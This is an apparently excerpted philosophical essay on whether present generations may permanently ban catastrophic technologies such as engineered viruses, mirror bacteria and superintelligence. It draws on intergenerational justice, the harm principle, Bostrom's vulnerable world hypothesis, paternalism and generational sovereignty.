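# When may we deny later generations a catastrophic technology?

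## What it means to close a technology to later generations

Foreclosure means making an option unavailable, or very hard to regain, for people who will live later. It often happens by accident, as when hunters wipe out a species. Deliberate foreclosure raises its hardest questions when it concerns catastrophic technologies, those whose use or failure could kill a large share of humanity or do civilization lasting damage. A weapon made from an engineered virus is a clear example. Protective foreclosure occurs when the living make such a weapon unavailable to later generations because it endangers people other than those who would choose to use it. Whether they may do this to people who have had no say is a question for moral and political philosophy and for anyone drafting a ban.

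Most control of technology is milder than foreclosure. A government that regulates nuclear reactors by licensing them lets anyone who meets the conditions build one. A moratorium stops research for a set time, such as five years, or until someone has finished a safety study, and the work then resumes unless somebody renews the halt. Foreclosure lasts until later people take some active and probably expensive step to reverse it. These categories can overlap, since a licence whose conditions nobody can meet is in effect a ban, and a ninety-year moratorium is in effect foreclosure for anyone whose whole life falls within it.

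People can close a technology to later generations by destroying the materials, forbidding the activity by law, or withholding the knowledge of how to carry it out. Later generations can read a law, dispute it and repeal it, unless its drafters entrenched it, that is, made it harder to change than ordinary law. If a virus collection has been destroyed, they at least know what is missing and can rebuild it if the know-how survives. Once a virus's genetic sequence is public, destroying the last samples means only that anyone who wants the virus needs the time and skill to rebuild it. Withholding knowledge may be the most complete of the three means when it works, but it is surely the least accountable. People who have never heard of an option cannot ask for it back or prepare a defence against someone who rediscovers it.

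### Near and remote successors

*Justice Between Generations* (Meijers 2018) distinguishes two senses of "generation". An age group is everyone of a certain age, such as people in their twenties, and people pass through it. A birth cohort is everyone born in a certain period, and its members belong to it for life. Foreclosure concerns cohorts. Some of the cohorts that a ban will bind are already here as children, or will be born while the people who made it are still alive. They can argue with those people, vote against them and perhaps overturn the ban. Others will be born after everyone who made the ban has died, and for them it will simply be part of the world they inherit.

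The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power between the living and remote later generations. The living can shape what later people want, worsen their circumstances, narrow their options, and even decide how many of them there will be and who they are. Remote later people have almost no power over the living in return. Power among contemporaries can shift, since this year's minority may govern next year and a neighbour whom you injure can injure you back. The entry adds that if people have interests in what happens after their deaths, such as whether an institution they built survives, later people can set those interests back. This power is limited because later people cannot use it to bargain with the living.

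The dead cannot enforce their will. Later people hold all the power in their own time and can repeal any law they inherit, but they cannot choose their starting point. A legal ban therefore makes less use of the asymmetry between generations than a destroyed stockpile or a lost method does.

Some philosophers conclude from the asymmetry that people whose lives will never overlap with yours have no rights against you. They rely on the will theory, under which a person holds a right only if that person can demand or waive its enforcement. On the rival interest theory, a right need only protect some interest of the person who holds it, and later people will certainly have interests. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, goes further and argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons". The interest theory is the better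 one for judging a ban. Palombella (2023), in *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, gives the example of a bomb set to go off in thirty years. Whoever plants it is just as responsible to the children it hits, even though they were not yet born when it was planted.

The bomb also shows that the asymmetry works through building as well as through banning. A generation that develops and publishes a method for making a plague also binds its successors, who may find this harder to undo than a law. Edith Brown Weiss (1990) points out in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* that ancient irrigators turned parts of the Tigris-Euphrates valley into desert, but the damage was regional; the power to alter the whole globe irreversibly is new. So nobody can escape the problem simply by declining to ban a technology. Palombella holds that sparing later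 people fundamental threats, including global warming, nuclear devastation and genetic manipulation, is a matter of justice and not of generosity, but that imposing our own idea of a good life on them shades into paternalism, restricting people's choices for their own good because one does not trust their judgement. An advocate of a permanent ban has to show that it spares later people a fundamental threat and does not impose our idea of a good life on them.

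### The conservation of options

Brown Weiss, a scholar of international law at Georgetown University, made the best-known attempt to say what choices the living owe later generations. It is based on an analogy with the law of trusts. In *The Planetary Trust* (Brown Weiss, 1984), each generation is both a trustee, looking after the planet for those who follow, and a beneficiary entitled to use it. To find the terms of the trust, she borrows a device from the philosopher John Rawls and imagines a generation that does not know where in time it falls. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Brown Weiss, 2008) argues that such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does.

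Brown Weiss derives three principles, which she calls conservation of options, of quality and of access. Quality means leaving the planet no worse on balance, and access means fair use of what earlier people left. Conservation of options is the one that bears on bans. As she states it in *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources* (1993), each generation must conserve the diversity of the natural and cultural resource base, so that it does not "unduly restrict" the options later people have for solving their problems and satisfying their own values. Each generation is also entitled to diversity comparable to what its predecessors enjoyed. New technology can help meet this duty, for example by providing a substitute for something that people have used up.

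The principle allows for our ignorance of what later people will value. One of Brown Weiss's criteria for a sound principle, in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, is that nobody should need to predict this. Her example is helium-bearing natural gas, which producers burned off before anyone recognized its worth, and which they would have said they were not wasting.

Brown Weiss wrote about rivers, aquifers, species and climate, and her principle has no provision for dangerous inventions. Read literally, it means that the range of choices must never shrink, so losing the recipe for a plague would be a loss to later generations. The helium example lends this some support, because people have wrongly judged things worthless before.

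Brown Weiss's own qualifications point away from that reading, though. She says the duty to conserve options is to keep the components of diversity that make the whole most robust, not to maximize diversity, because a single crop is fragile but too much variety can make an ecosystem unstable. A plague recipe does not obviously make anything more robust. Her word "unduly" also implies that some restrictions are justified. And the imagined generation that does not know its place in time has a strong reason to want the recipe gone, which follows from her device although she does not spell it out. Any earlier generation that held the recipe might have used it, and the option is worth something only to people who live to receive it.

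This seems enough to settle the case of the plague itself, but not of the laboratory skills needed to produce it. Those skills overlap with the ones used to produce vaccines, so a ban broad enough to work may also prevent vaccines, which are clearly the kind of thing the principle is meant to protect.

### Freedom and survival in the UNESCO declaration

The same tension appears in UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*, which its General Conference adopted on 12 November 1997. Under Article 2, people should do all they can to secure "full freedom of choice" over political, economic and social systems for themselves and their successors. Under Article 3, the living should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind. Under Article 4, scientific and technological progress must not harm life on Earth, and under Article 6 it should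 not impair the preservation of the human or any other species.

Read narrowly, Article 2 does not conflict with denying later generations a doomsday weapon. It covers systems of government and economy, and a people can choose a monarchy or a commune without owning such a weapon. A conflict arises if keeping the weapon away for good requires a permanent inspectorate with powers no later parliament can revoke, because the living would then have chosen part of their successors' political system for them. Much the same happens if they forbid a technology on which a whole economy would have depended.

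UNESCO's members gave no rule for ranking the articles. The wording slightly favours survival, since Article 2 is about making an effort, whereas Article 3 ends by saying that the nature and form of human life "must not" be undermined. A better argument is that people have to exist to choose freely. But this puts survival first only when survival really is at stake. It doesn't entitle a government to use a remote or speculative danger as grounds for deciding how later generations will live. The declaration has limited force in any case. Article 12 relies on education, training and information to put it into effect, and as Brown Weiss observes, the declaration contains obligations of the living but no rights of future generations. She thinks the omission matters because people who have only obligations may act out of noblesse oblige, while rights would oblige them to consider the perspective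 of future generations.

### Counting options and weighing them

Both Brown Weiss and UNESCO treat a range of choices as something one generation can owe another. Judging how much a ban takes away requires an account of what a range of choices is and how to measure it. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt 2023) provides one, treating freedom as a matter of which options are open to a person and which are closed. Schmidt adopts the ability view, on which a person is free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. Other theorists require only that no other person stands in the way. On the ability view, an unenforced ban takes little freedom from later people, since they can still do what it forbids, while losing the method removes the option entirely, no matter who lost it or why.

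A person's overall freedom is then some function of all the particular things that person is free to do. The simplest measure counts them, but it is hard to decide what counts as one option. Schmidt remarks that two wine cellars give you more freedom than two bottles of wine, although there are two of each. Similarly, a ban on engineered plagues could remove a single option, or one for every strain and every city, depending on how we divide up the options. However we divide them, a pure count gives the option of making a plague the same weight as the option of making a painkiller.

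Most writers on the subject therefore weight options by quality, so that a better option adds more to overall freedom than a worse one. Schmidt assumes some such weighting without settling the standard of value behind it. An objector will reply that living people would be judging the quality of later people's options, although Schmidt's own case for freedom rests partly on the living not knowing what later people will want. Freedom has what the philosopher Ian Carter calls non-specific value, like money, which is worth having before you know what you will want to buy. Schmidt adds that later people will probably want to lead lives very unlike ours.

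The objection is a good one against grading options by today's tastes, but much weaker against grading them by their effect on other people's options. For the latter, Schmidt draws on the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti's idea that how free you are also depends on how likely you are to be able to use your options. If your partner has resolved to play Russian roulette with you in your sleep this year, you are already less free, even if the gun never fires.

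An invented calculation shows what follows. Suppose each person has *N* ordinary options worth one unit apiece, and that a dangerous technology would add a further option worth *w*. Suppose too that its mere availability brings a probability *r* of a catastrophe in which everyone loses everything. Without the technology a person's expected freedom is *N*. With it, expected freedom is (1 − *r*)(*N* + *w*), which is the larger figure only if

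*w* > *rN* / (1 − *r*).

With a hundred ordinary options and a 5 per cent risk, the new option would have to be worth more than five ordinary ones to justify the risk. For a person who would never use it and gains nothing when others do, its value, *w*, is zero, so no risk is worth taking. A simple count that ignored the risk would favour adding the new option, by 101 options to 100.

So a concern for freedom can favour a ban. Schmidt reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, holding that we have reason not to engineer dangerous viruses because doing so makes a future with a great deal of freedom less likely. But *w* is not always small. Schmidt says that advanced AI might permanently entrench a dictatorship, but might also free people from much of the work they would rather not do. When an option is both very dangerous and very valuable, the formula only identifies which quantities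 are in dispute.

Schmidt also gives reasons for caution about making any decision final. Later people are likely to know more than we do and will understand their own circumstances better, so it is often wise to keep a choice open until more is known. Economists call the value of keeping it open "option value". It is a reason to avoid both releasing a technology that nobody can withdraw and imposing a ban that nobody can lift.

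### What a judge of a ban has to ask

The first question about a proposed ban is whom the technology would endanger. The harm principle permits the use of power to restrain people in order to prevent harm to others, so it matters whether the victims would be the users themselves, their contemporaries or people who live later. The second question is whether the ban is paternalistic or violates generational sovereignty, which is a generation's standing and power to decide what falls in its own time. If the proposal survives those objections, the third question is whether the danger is great enough and likely enough to justify what later people would lose, including cures and comforts nobody has yet thought of.

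The remaining questions are practical, but philosophers should not neglect them. Can anyone keep the technology out of reach, or would a ban only leave it to those who ignore bans? How hard should the ban be to lift, and should it have a reopening condition, a stated test that must be met first? What might the enforcers do with the powers they would need, over a century or more? A ban can pass every earlier test and still fail this last one if the powers used to prevent one catastrophe make another more likely. Two current proposals raise all of these questions. One would stop work towards mirror bacteria, which are organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The other would prohibit superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

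## Whom the technology would endanger

A technology may endanger the people who choose to use it, contemporaries who never agreed to the risk, or children and people not yet born. The difference matters because of the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. According to Wolf, in *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law*, the principle holds that a law may limit people's liberty only if it prevents harm to others. It forbids legal moralism, in which a law merely compels people to do what others think good or right.

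A follower of Mill would have no grounds for banning a drug that gives its users great pleasure but kills one in ten of them, provided they are adults who know the risk. If the drug also made its users contagious, so that people around them began to die, there would be very good grounds for a ban. Most catastrophic technologies resemble the contagious drug because, like an engineered plague, they would endanger people who had not accepted the risk.

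### Harm to people not yet born

Mill's principle does not require the people harmed to be alive already. Wolf argues that anyone who accepts it should treat future harms like present ones, though he allows that future harms may be less certain. He borrows a case that Toby Page invented in 1977, in which an official must decide whether to approve a project to draw extra energy from the sun for two hundred years. The project would triple national output at almost no cost, but it would make the sun explode in 2180. Everyone who approved it would be dead by then and may have lived very well, but the explosion would kill everybody alive in 2180, none of whom had agreed to the project.

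In *The principle of liberty and legal representation of posterity* (2006), Kristian Skagen Ekeli argues that the principle of liberty can justify letting courts appoint guardians for future generations. Someone who cares about posterity's welfare would apply for a guardian in a dispute that the law can settle, and the guardian could then sue on posterity's behalf. The Philippine Supreme Court has already gone some way in this direction. Wolf describes a 1993 case about logging contracts in which it held that the constitutional right to a healthy ecology belongs to future citizens as well as living ones.

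In an earlier article, Skagen Ekeli gives two conditions that together make it wrong to impose a risk on later generations, unless something outweighs that wrong. The risk must threaten their ability to meet their physiological needs, and its assessment must rest on scientifically based scenarios of harm. The risk of an engineered plague could easily meet both conditions. Under the second condition, a government could not ban something on a hunch, but the condition offers no protection against a danger that scientists have missed.

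### How a few people can endanger everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), classifies the ways a new technology could devastate civilization. He starts from roughly the present world order, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He calls the world vulnerable if, under these conditions, some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not.

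He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He sets this threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He says that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions.

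In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a small minority of individuals is enough to cause disaster. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. If everybody in a world of ten billion people could build a weapon that kills a million, and 99.9 per cent of them would never use it, that would leave ten million who might. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, we should expect ten attacks and ten million deaths every year. A year with no attack would occur about once in 22,000 years.

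At that rate, the deaths would take 150 years to reach Bostrom's threshold, which is 1.5 billion people in this world. If each weapon killed a billion people instead, the second attack would pass the threshold, probably within months. Bostrom makes the same point by imagining a five-person team that works for a year to make a weapon. If the team made one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction, but if it made a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

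Some people would use such a weapon even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, or ten thousand in the imagined world. He suggests that halving the group might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and if one is enough, five thousand are as dangerous as ten thousand. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that the group is not a fixed share of humanity and that totalitarian rule enlarges it. This is plausible, but his main example is a character in a novel.

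Almost everyone whom a ban on the weapon restrains is harmless. In the imagined world, 9.99 billion people lose an option they would never have used. That loss is very small, and nobody can identify the dangerous people beforehand. A strict reader of Mill might still object that the ban restricts harmless people because of what others would do. This objection becomes serious when the banned technology also has uses that the harmless majority wants.

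In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them, even if they aren't fanatics. Bostrom asks what the Cold War would have been like if each side could easily have tracked the other's missile submarines. Each side might then have expected to survive if it struck first, and fear that the other would do so could have started a war. That war would also have endangered the citizens of every country that had no part in the conflict.

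In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly damaging, and the combined result is a disaster. Bostrom's example is a global warming several times worse than the real one. He imagines an act that devastates civilization if half the world does it, and guesses that saving each person less than 1 per cent of a year's income might be enough to tempt that many. The users and the victims are largely the same people, but each has consented only to their own small contribution, and they suffer from billions of contributions by others. The harm principle therefore still applies, but a ban has to restrain nearly everyone and not just a dangerous few.

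A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk of accidental devastation. Even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead with the experiment, because they would wrongly believe that its benefits outweigh its risks. Bostrom's example is a particle experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. He thinks this extremely unlikely, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Consent means little in such a case, since people who agree to an experiment because of a mistaken calculation have not agreed to the danger they actually face.

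### Freedom lost and freedom gained

The harmless majority also gains something from a ban, and Schmidt's account of freedom makes it possible to estimate how much. Keep the earlier assumptions that each person has *N* ordinary options worth one unit apiece, and that making the dangerous option available brings a probability *r* of everyone's losing everything. Now let *P* be the whole population and *U* the number of people to whom the new option is worth anything. Making it available raises the total of expected freedom only if its worth to each of those people, *w*, satisfies

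*w* > (*P* / *U*) × *rN* / (1 − *r*).

If ten billion people have a hundred ordinary options each, ten million of them value the option, and the risk is 5 per cent, then *w* has to exceed about 5,260 units, which is more than fifty times the value of everything else the option's users can do. Denying them the option therefore raises total freedom by a wide margin, even if we count their loss in full.

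If a risk by itself makes people less free, as in Ferretti's point about Russian roulette, then imposing it wrongs them whether or not disaster follows. People who live among owners of a catastrophic weapon face such a risk from the day the weapon becomes available, so a government may act before anyone is hurt.

The argument would be too broad if every imposed risk justified a ban. Each car on the road makes a pedestrian slightly less likely to reach old age. But cars give a great many people, including most pedestrians, much more freedom, so *U* is large and *r* is tiny. We have to weigh the loss that Ferretti identifies against what an option adds, and that loss becomes decisive when the risk is large and few people gain.

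The same argument applies to children and later generations once they exist, since a child born among the owners of such a weapon is less free from birth. A catastrophe can also reduce the freedom of its survivors. Schmidt points out that COVID-19 did this through lockdowns, poverty and slower economic progress, besides cutting lives short. But the argument does not cover people who are never born, because they have no freedom to lose.

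### When everyone alive agrees

Suppose every living person wants a technology that will cure ageing if it works and kill everybody if it fails. If it fails, there will be no later generation to complain. Since everyone alive is willing, the harm principle seems to protect nobody in this case, although the whole human future is at stake.

This result follows from a person-affecting view, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents the argument that it is implausible that anyone has a right to exist, and that preventing someone's existence does not harm that merely possible person. In Page's example, the victims of the exploding sun would be the people alive in 2180, not those who might have been born in 2181.

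Some philosophers would deny that even the people of 2180 are victims. They rely on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made central to the subject. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they conceive, and so who is born. The encyclopedia cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not otherwise exist. After two centuries of extra solar energy, surely everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the project has not harmed anyone who exists because of it and has a life worth living.

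Wolf answers that the wrong does not depend on who the victims are. A person who rolls a boulder down a mountain wrongs anyone on the path below, whoever they turn out to be. The encyclopedia entry makes this more exact with a threshold notion of harm: an act can harm people by leaving them below a minimum they are owed, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Used alone, this notion oddly implies that stealing a rich man's car does not harm him, because he stays above the minimum. The entry therefore discusses combining it with the ordinary comparison to how a person would otherwise have fared, wherever that comparison is possible. On either version, the people of 2180 have a complaint, because dying when the sun explodes would put them below any plausible minimum.

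The non-identity problem is a weak argument against bans, because it applies to bans as well. A ban that affects a whole economy will also change who is born. If people in the distant future cannot complain about a plague that their existence depends on, they cannot complain about such a ban either. An opponent of bans who appeals to the problem therefore cannot also claim that a ban would harm those people.

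Neither the boulder example nor the threshold argument covers extinction itself. Extinction would leave nobody on the path and nobody below the minimum, except the living people who die, and in the imagined case they agreed. Skagen Ekeli's first condition doesn't cover it either, since a generation that never exists has no physiological needs.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk the living might accept if only their own interests counted. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence, he supposes, would hold everyone's death rate at about that of a healthy twenty-year-old, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching it now and not forgoing it for ever raises life expectancy when

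(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery, since the patients are dying anyway.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. The simple model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the technology might be safer. Bostrom's fuller models include that option and some aversion to risk, and in many cases the best delay is months or a few years. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one, although it might form part of a more plausible view.

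An obvious reply to the hard case is that everyone alive always includes infants, who cannot consent. But parents consent to dangerous surgery for a child who would die without it. On Bostrom's assumptions, a child with seventy years left gains life expectancy from a launch with any risk below 95 per cent, so a guardian who looked only at life expectancy might accept. But the child, unlike a dying grandparent, could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer earlier launch dates than those who are comfortable and secure. A guardian may accept a risk for the child's sake, but has no authority to expose the child to extra risk for the grandparent's sake.

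This conflict of interests also makes unanimity very unlikely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. One such refusal prevents unanimous consent. But a rule against any risk that anyone objects to would have stopped vaccines and aeroplanes. A refusal should count for more as the risk to the person refusing grows. When that risk is a substantial chance of death, it is too simple to say that a majority can consent on the person's behalf.

 

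Neither reply addresses the imagined case in which everyone actually agrees. Schmidt borrows an argument from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that might. Scheffler argues that if humanity could no longer have children, much of what we do, such as research, writing novels and building good institutions, would lose much of its value for us. Extinction is therefore bad for the living in a way that life expectancy does not measure. This gives people a reason to refuse the gamble, but if they understood that reason and still agreed, it would not invalidate their consent.

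If everyone fully consented to the gamble, the only remaining objection would appeal to impersonal value. On an impersonal view, an outcome's value depends on more than how it affects the interests of actual people, so a world with a long and flourishing future can be better than an empty one even though the empty one wrongs nobody. According to the encyclopedia entry, many theorists think that a plausible ethics between generations must be at least partly impersonal. Parfit supported this by comparing two medical programmes. One treats a condition in the womb, and the other advises women to delay conception until the condition has cleared, so that different children are born. Only the first programme helps particular children, but Parfit thought this should make no difference to our choice. The example is persuasive about how well off people should be, whoever they are, but we need a further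 premise to conclude that it is bad for there to be no people at all.

That premise is a problem for followers of Mill, because forbidding a gamble that everyone has accepted, for the sake of value that belongs to nobody in particular, looks very much like legal moralism. The strength of Schmidt's liberal case against extinction also depends on whether value can be impersonal. Extinction is a terrible loss if freedom is something to promote and more free people are better than fewer, but Schmidt concedes that the reason to prevent it is much weaker if freedom is only something to respect in the people who have it. Few real bans depend on settling this question, because a real catastrophe would kill children and people who had refused the risk. But an advocate who wants to add trillions of unborn people to the victims has to defend an impersonal view openly, because the harm principle doesn't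 justify counting them.

### When a ban covers more than the danger

The harm argument supports banning only what endangers others, and a careless drafter can easily ban more. In Bostrom's story of the easily made bomb, the American government tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It closes every university physics department and forces out staff and students without being able to tell them why. In that story the knowledge itself is dangerous, so there is at least a reason for a broad ban. In the real world, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Banning all nuclear physics would have denied patients radiotherapy in order to prevent bombs, which controlling those materials could do more directly.

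Bostrom himself recommends something much narrower. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because the technique could let people make bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants, while its benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear power. He rejects giving up technological development in general, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that governments ban products such as leaded petrol and asbestos, but not the basic research that made them possible. He long accepted this as a principle but now doubts that it should hold for ever, because research might uncover what he calls "recipes for ruin", instructions for causing immense destruction that are simple and cheap to follow. If such a recipe followed easily from some branch of basic science, a ban on using it would come too late.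 The doubt is reasonable, but it justifies restricting a field only when somebody can show that the science would lead easily to a weapon.

The people a technology endangers can also change over time. Nielsen notes that whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Research that threatens everyone today might threaten hardly anyone once there is a good vaccine, and a ban that once made sense would then restrict people while protecting almost no one.

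Someone drafting a ban can avoid much of this by asking whom each forbidden activity endangers, rather than whether the whole field is dangerous. The answer is least clear where safe and dangerous work use the same equipment, such as DNA synthesis machines. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of machines being sold to everyone. A laboratory could still order DNA for a vaccine, but anyone who wanted DNA to make a plague would have to get the order past the supplier.

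## Whether the ban is paternalistic or overrides later generations' self-rule

People who inherit a ban may agree that the technology is dangerous and still resent the ban. They may complain that it is paternalistic, because their predecessors distrusted their judgement and restricted them for their own good. Or they may complain that the decision was theirs to make, even if their predecessors trusted their judgement. A ban can be open to one complaint without the other. For example, a parliament that bans a plague weapon to protect bystanders is not being paternalistic, but if it also forbids every later parliament to reconsider, it is making a decision that belongs to their time.

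### Bengtson's three conditions

Bengtson (2019), in *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, argues that we can be paternalistic towards people who don't exist yet, even though they have no wishes to override, if three conditions hold. The act must not prevent the future person from coming into existence. It must concern a choice that she could make for herself without significant disadvantage. And the living must not be significantly uncertain, when they act, about what she will prefer. Even a ban that meets all three conditions is not paternalistic if it is meant to protect other people from her rather than to protect her from herself.

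The condition that a person must exist to be treated paternalistically matters least for a technology ban, because everyone who complains about an inherited ban exists. The condition excludes only people whose births the ban prevented. It would exclude more for human cloning, since a ban on cloning could not be paternalistic towards the clones it prevented. Such a ban could still be paternalistic towards couples who wanted to clone themselves.

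Much more depends on whether later people could make the choice themselves. A woman born in 2080 can decline a drug that harms only the person who swallows it, so a legislature that bans the drug today on her behalf is taking over a choice she could easily make. She cannot protect herself from an engineered plague in the same way, because declining to make one does not stop her neighbours from doing so. If we ask what a single person could do, this condition therefore separates cases in much the same way as the harm principle, and a ban on a technology that endangers others is not paternalistic.

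But later people can also act together, and a whole generation might be able to pass the ban for itself. Whether it could do so without serious disadvantage depends on timing. If laboratories will be able to make the plague next year, people born today will reach voting age long after the instructions have spread, and they would have to hunt down every copy. People alive now can act far more easily, and by Bengtson's condition doing so is not paternalistic. If the first working version is sixty years away, people fifty years from now could ban it about as easily as we can, and with better evidence. A ban today could then be paternalistic. Many real cases will fall in between, because companies and armies come to depend on a technology gradually, making a ban harder each year.

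Some of later people's preferences are easy to predict. Surely almost nobody in 2150 will want to die of an engineered plague. According to an article on Edinburgh University Press's blog (2024), later people will also need access to basic goods, but we have no idea what they will think of our conduct towards them, since no information travels back from the future. It is much harder to say whether they would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of such a plague in exchange for the medicines that the same laboratories could produce. A ban on the weapon alone therefore meets the condition, while a ban on the laboratories probably does not. Oddly, Bengtson's conditions clear only the broader ban of paternalism, though it takes more away from later people.

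### What remains when a ban is not paternalistic

This result suggests that answering these objections to the ban settles very little. Legislators who made no effort to learn what their successors might want would be more uncertain about it, and so less capable of paternalism. They could also abolish the agency that a later parliament would need to run its own ban, and then argue that later people could not impose the ban themselves without serious disadvantage.

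The conditions determine only whether an act is paternalistic, and one that is not can still be wrong. If a stranger throws away your unopened letters, he is not treating you like a child, because he has no idea what is in them or whether you would want them, but you have still lost them. Similarly, later people who lose a useful technology to a badly informed ban can object, on grounds of justice, that the living took something from them without good reason. Bengtson himself recommends approaching intergenerational questions through theories of justice as well as through paternalism. Even if a ban is not paternalistic, its defenders still have to show that the danger justifies the loss.

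### Protecting others while distrusting successors

Most real bans will have more than one motive. A parliament might ban engineered viruses because they could kill bystanders, and then entrench the ban because it expects later parliaments to be greedy or careless. Bengtson counts constitutional policies as paternalistic when living people adopt them because they do not trust future people to choose wisely. By this standard, the entrenchment seems paternalistic.

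Distrust alone does not make a restriction paternalistic. If you lock up a gun because your neighbour might shoot somebody else, you distrust him, but you are not doing it for his good. A ban that binds a later generation is harder to judge, because the people who might lift it and the people who would die belong to the same generation. If we think of a generation as one person, entrenching the ban protects that person from herself, but if we think of it as many people who disagree, the ban protects children and dissenters from a majority that would gamble with their lives. The second description is more accurate for any catastrophe that could reach people who voted against the risk, and much less accurate when the danger falls almost entirely on willing users.

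If a ban is motivated by both fear of a virus and distrust of later generations, one way to separate the motives is to ask what lawmakers would enact if they trusted later parliaments completely but still believed in the danger. They would probably still forbid anyone to make the virus, because even a wise generation contains a few murderers. But they might let a later parliament reopen the question. If so, a rule against reopening it rests on distrust alone and needs its own defence. The ban on making the virus remains justified even if the lawmakers were condescending, because their motives don't change how dangerous the virus is.

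### Whether one generation can rule another

The complaint about self-rule does not depend on motive. In *Generational Sovereignty*, Gosseries (2016) distinguishes jurisdictional sovereignty from effective, or political, sovereignty. Roughly, a generation has jurisdictional sovereignty if nobody else makes and enforces the law in its own time, and effective sovereignty if it has the power to decide what actually happens. A parliament in 2100 could have full legal authority over a coastline that is already under water, but little power over what happens there.

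Gosseries thinks that a small loss of jurisdiction can be compatible with a fairer distribution of effective power. He says this of most of the seventeen proposals in a book on institutions for future generations, which include an ombudsperson to speak for later people. Rutsche (2017) notes in *Institutions for Future Generations*, a review of that book, that few of the proposals need constitutional entrenchment. A ban on one weapon could likewise distribute effective power more fairly, despite the small loss of jurisdiction, if it saves later people from a disaster that would leave them unable to govern anything.

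The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, quoted in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries 2021), denies that later generations lose any jurisdiction. He argues that a law applies only as long as the government of the day affirms it. Later people are free to change it, and Beckman presumes that if they leave it alone, they are content with it. In his words, "only the future can enforce the law on the future". On this view, inspectors who close a laboratory in 2130 act on the authority of the people of 2130, no matter when the law was passed.

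One difficulty is that generations overlap. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, points out that people born just after a law passes had no vote on it and then remain a minority for decades. In a stable population where everyone lives to 80 and votes from 18, people born after the ban would make up half the population after 40 years, but half the electorate only after 49. If repeal needed a two-thirds majority and all the older voters opposed it, the younger ones would have to wait about 59 years. However, people do not vote strictly by year of birth. Gosseries adds that a split between generations over a constitution is no different in kind from a split between men and women. In both cases, living opponents rather than the dead block the change.

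Beckman (2025) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* that one generation governs another only if it has de facto authority, meaning authority that works in practice, and that this is unlikely ever to exist between generations. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) challenge him even where generations do not overlap. They hold that later people are subject to the will of the dead if the dead sought to guide their behaviour, and if later officials treat the inherited rules as reasons for acting and can enforce them. On this view, the inspector of 2130 would be carrying out the instructions of people long dead.

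Beckman seems right that the statute is powerless without the support of the inspector's contemporaries. But he infers too much from their failure to repeal it. They may dislike the ban but lack the votes, or other countries may hold them to a treaty. Gosseries describes a similar case, in which people want to repudiate a foreign debt incurred by a generation now dead, but living foreigners demand repayment. He concludes that the dead do not rule us even then, although inherited rules can be "sticky" and hard to change. A scientist who wants the technology in 2130 will care more about how hard the ban is to change than about whether the dead are officially ruling her.

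### Destruction leaves nothing to repeal

Beckman's reply works for laws because a law needs continuing support. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law, in force in 2021, that requires special commemorations in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians abolish the duty in 2114, it no longer binds them. But if people today destroy the last samples of a virus and every record of how to make it, voters in 2114 cannot bring the virus back by repealing a law. The decision would stand even if every one of them opposed it.

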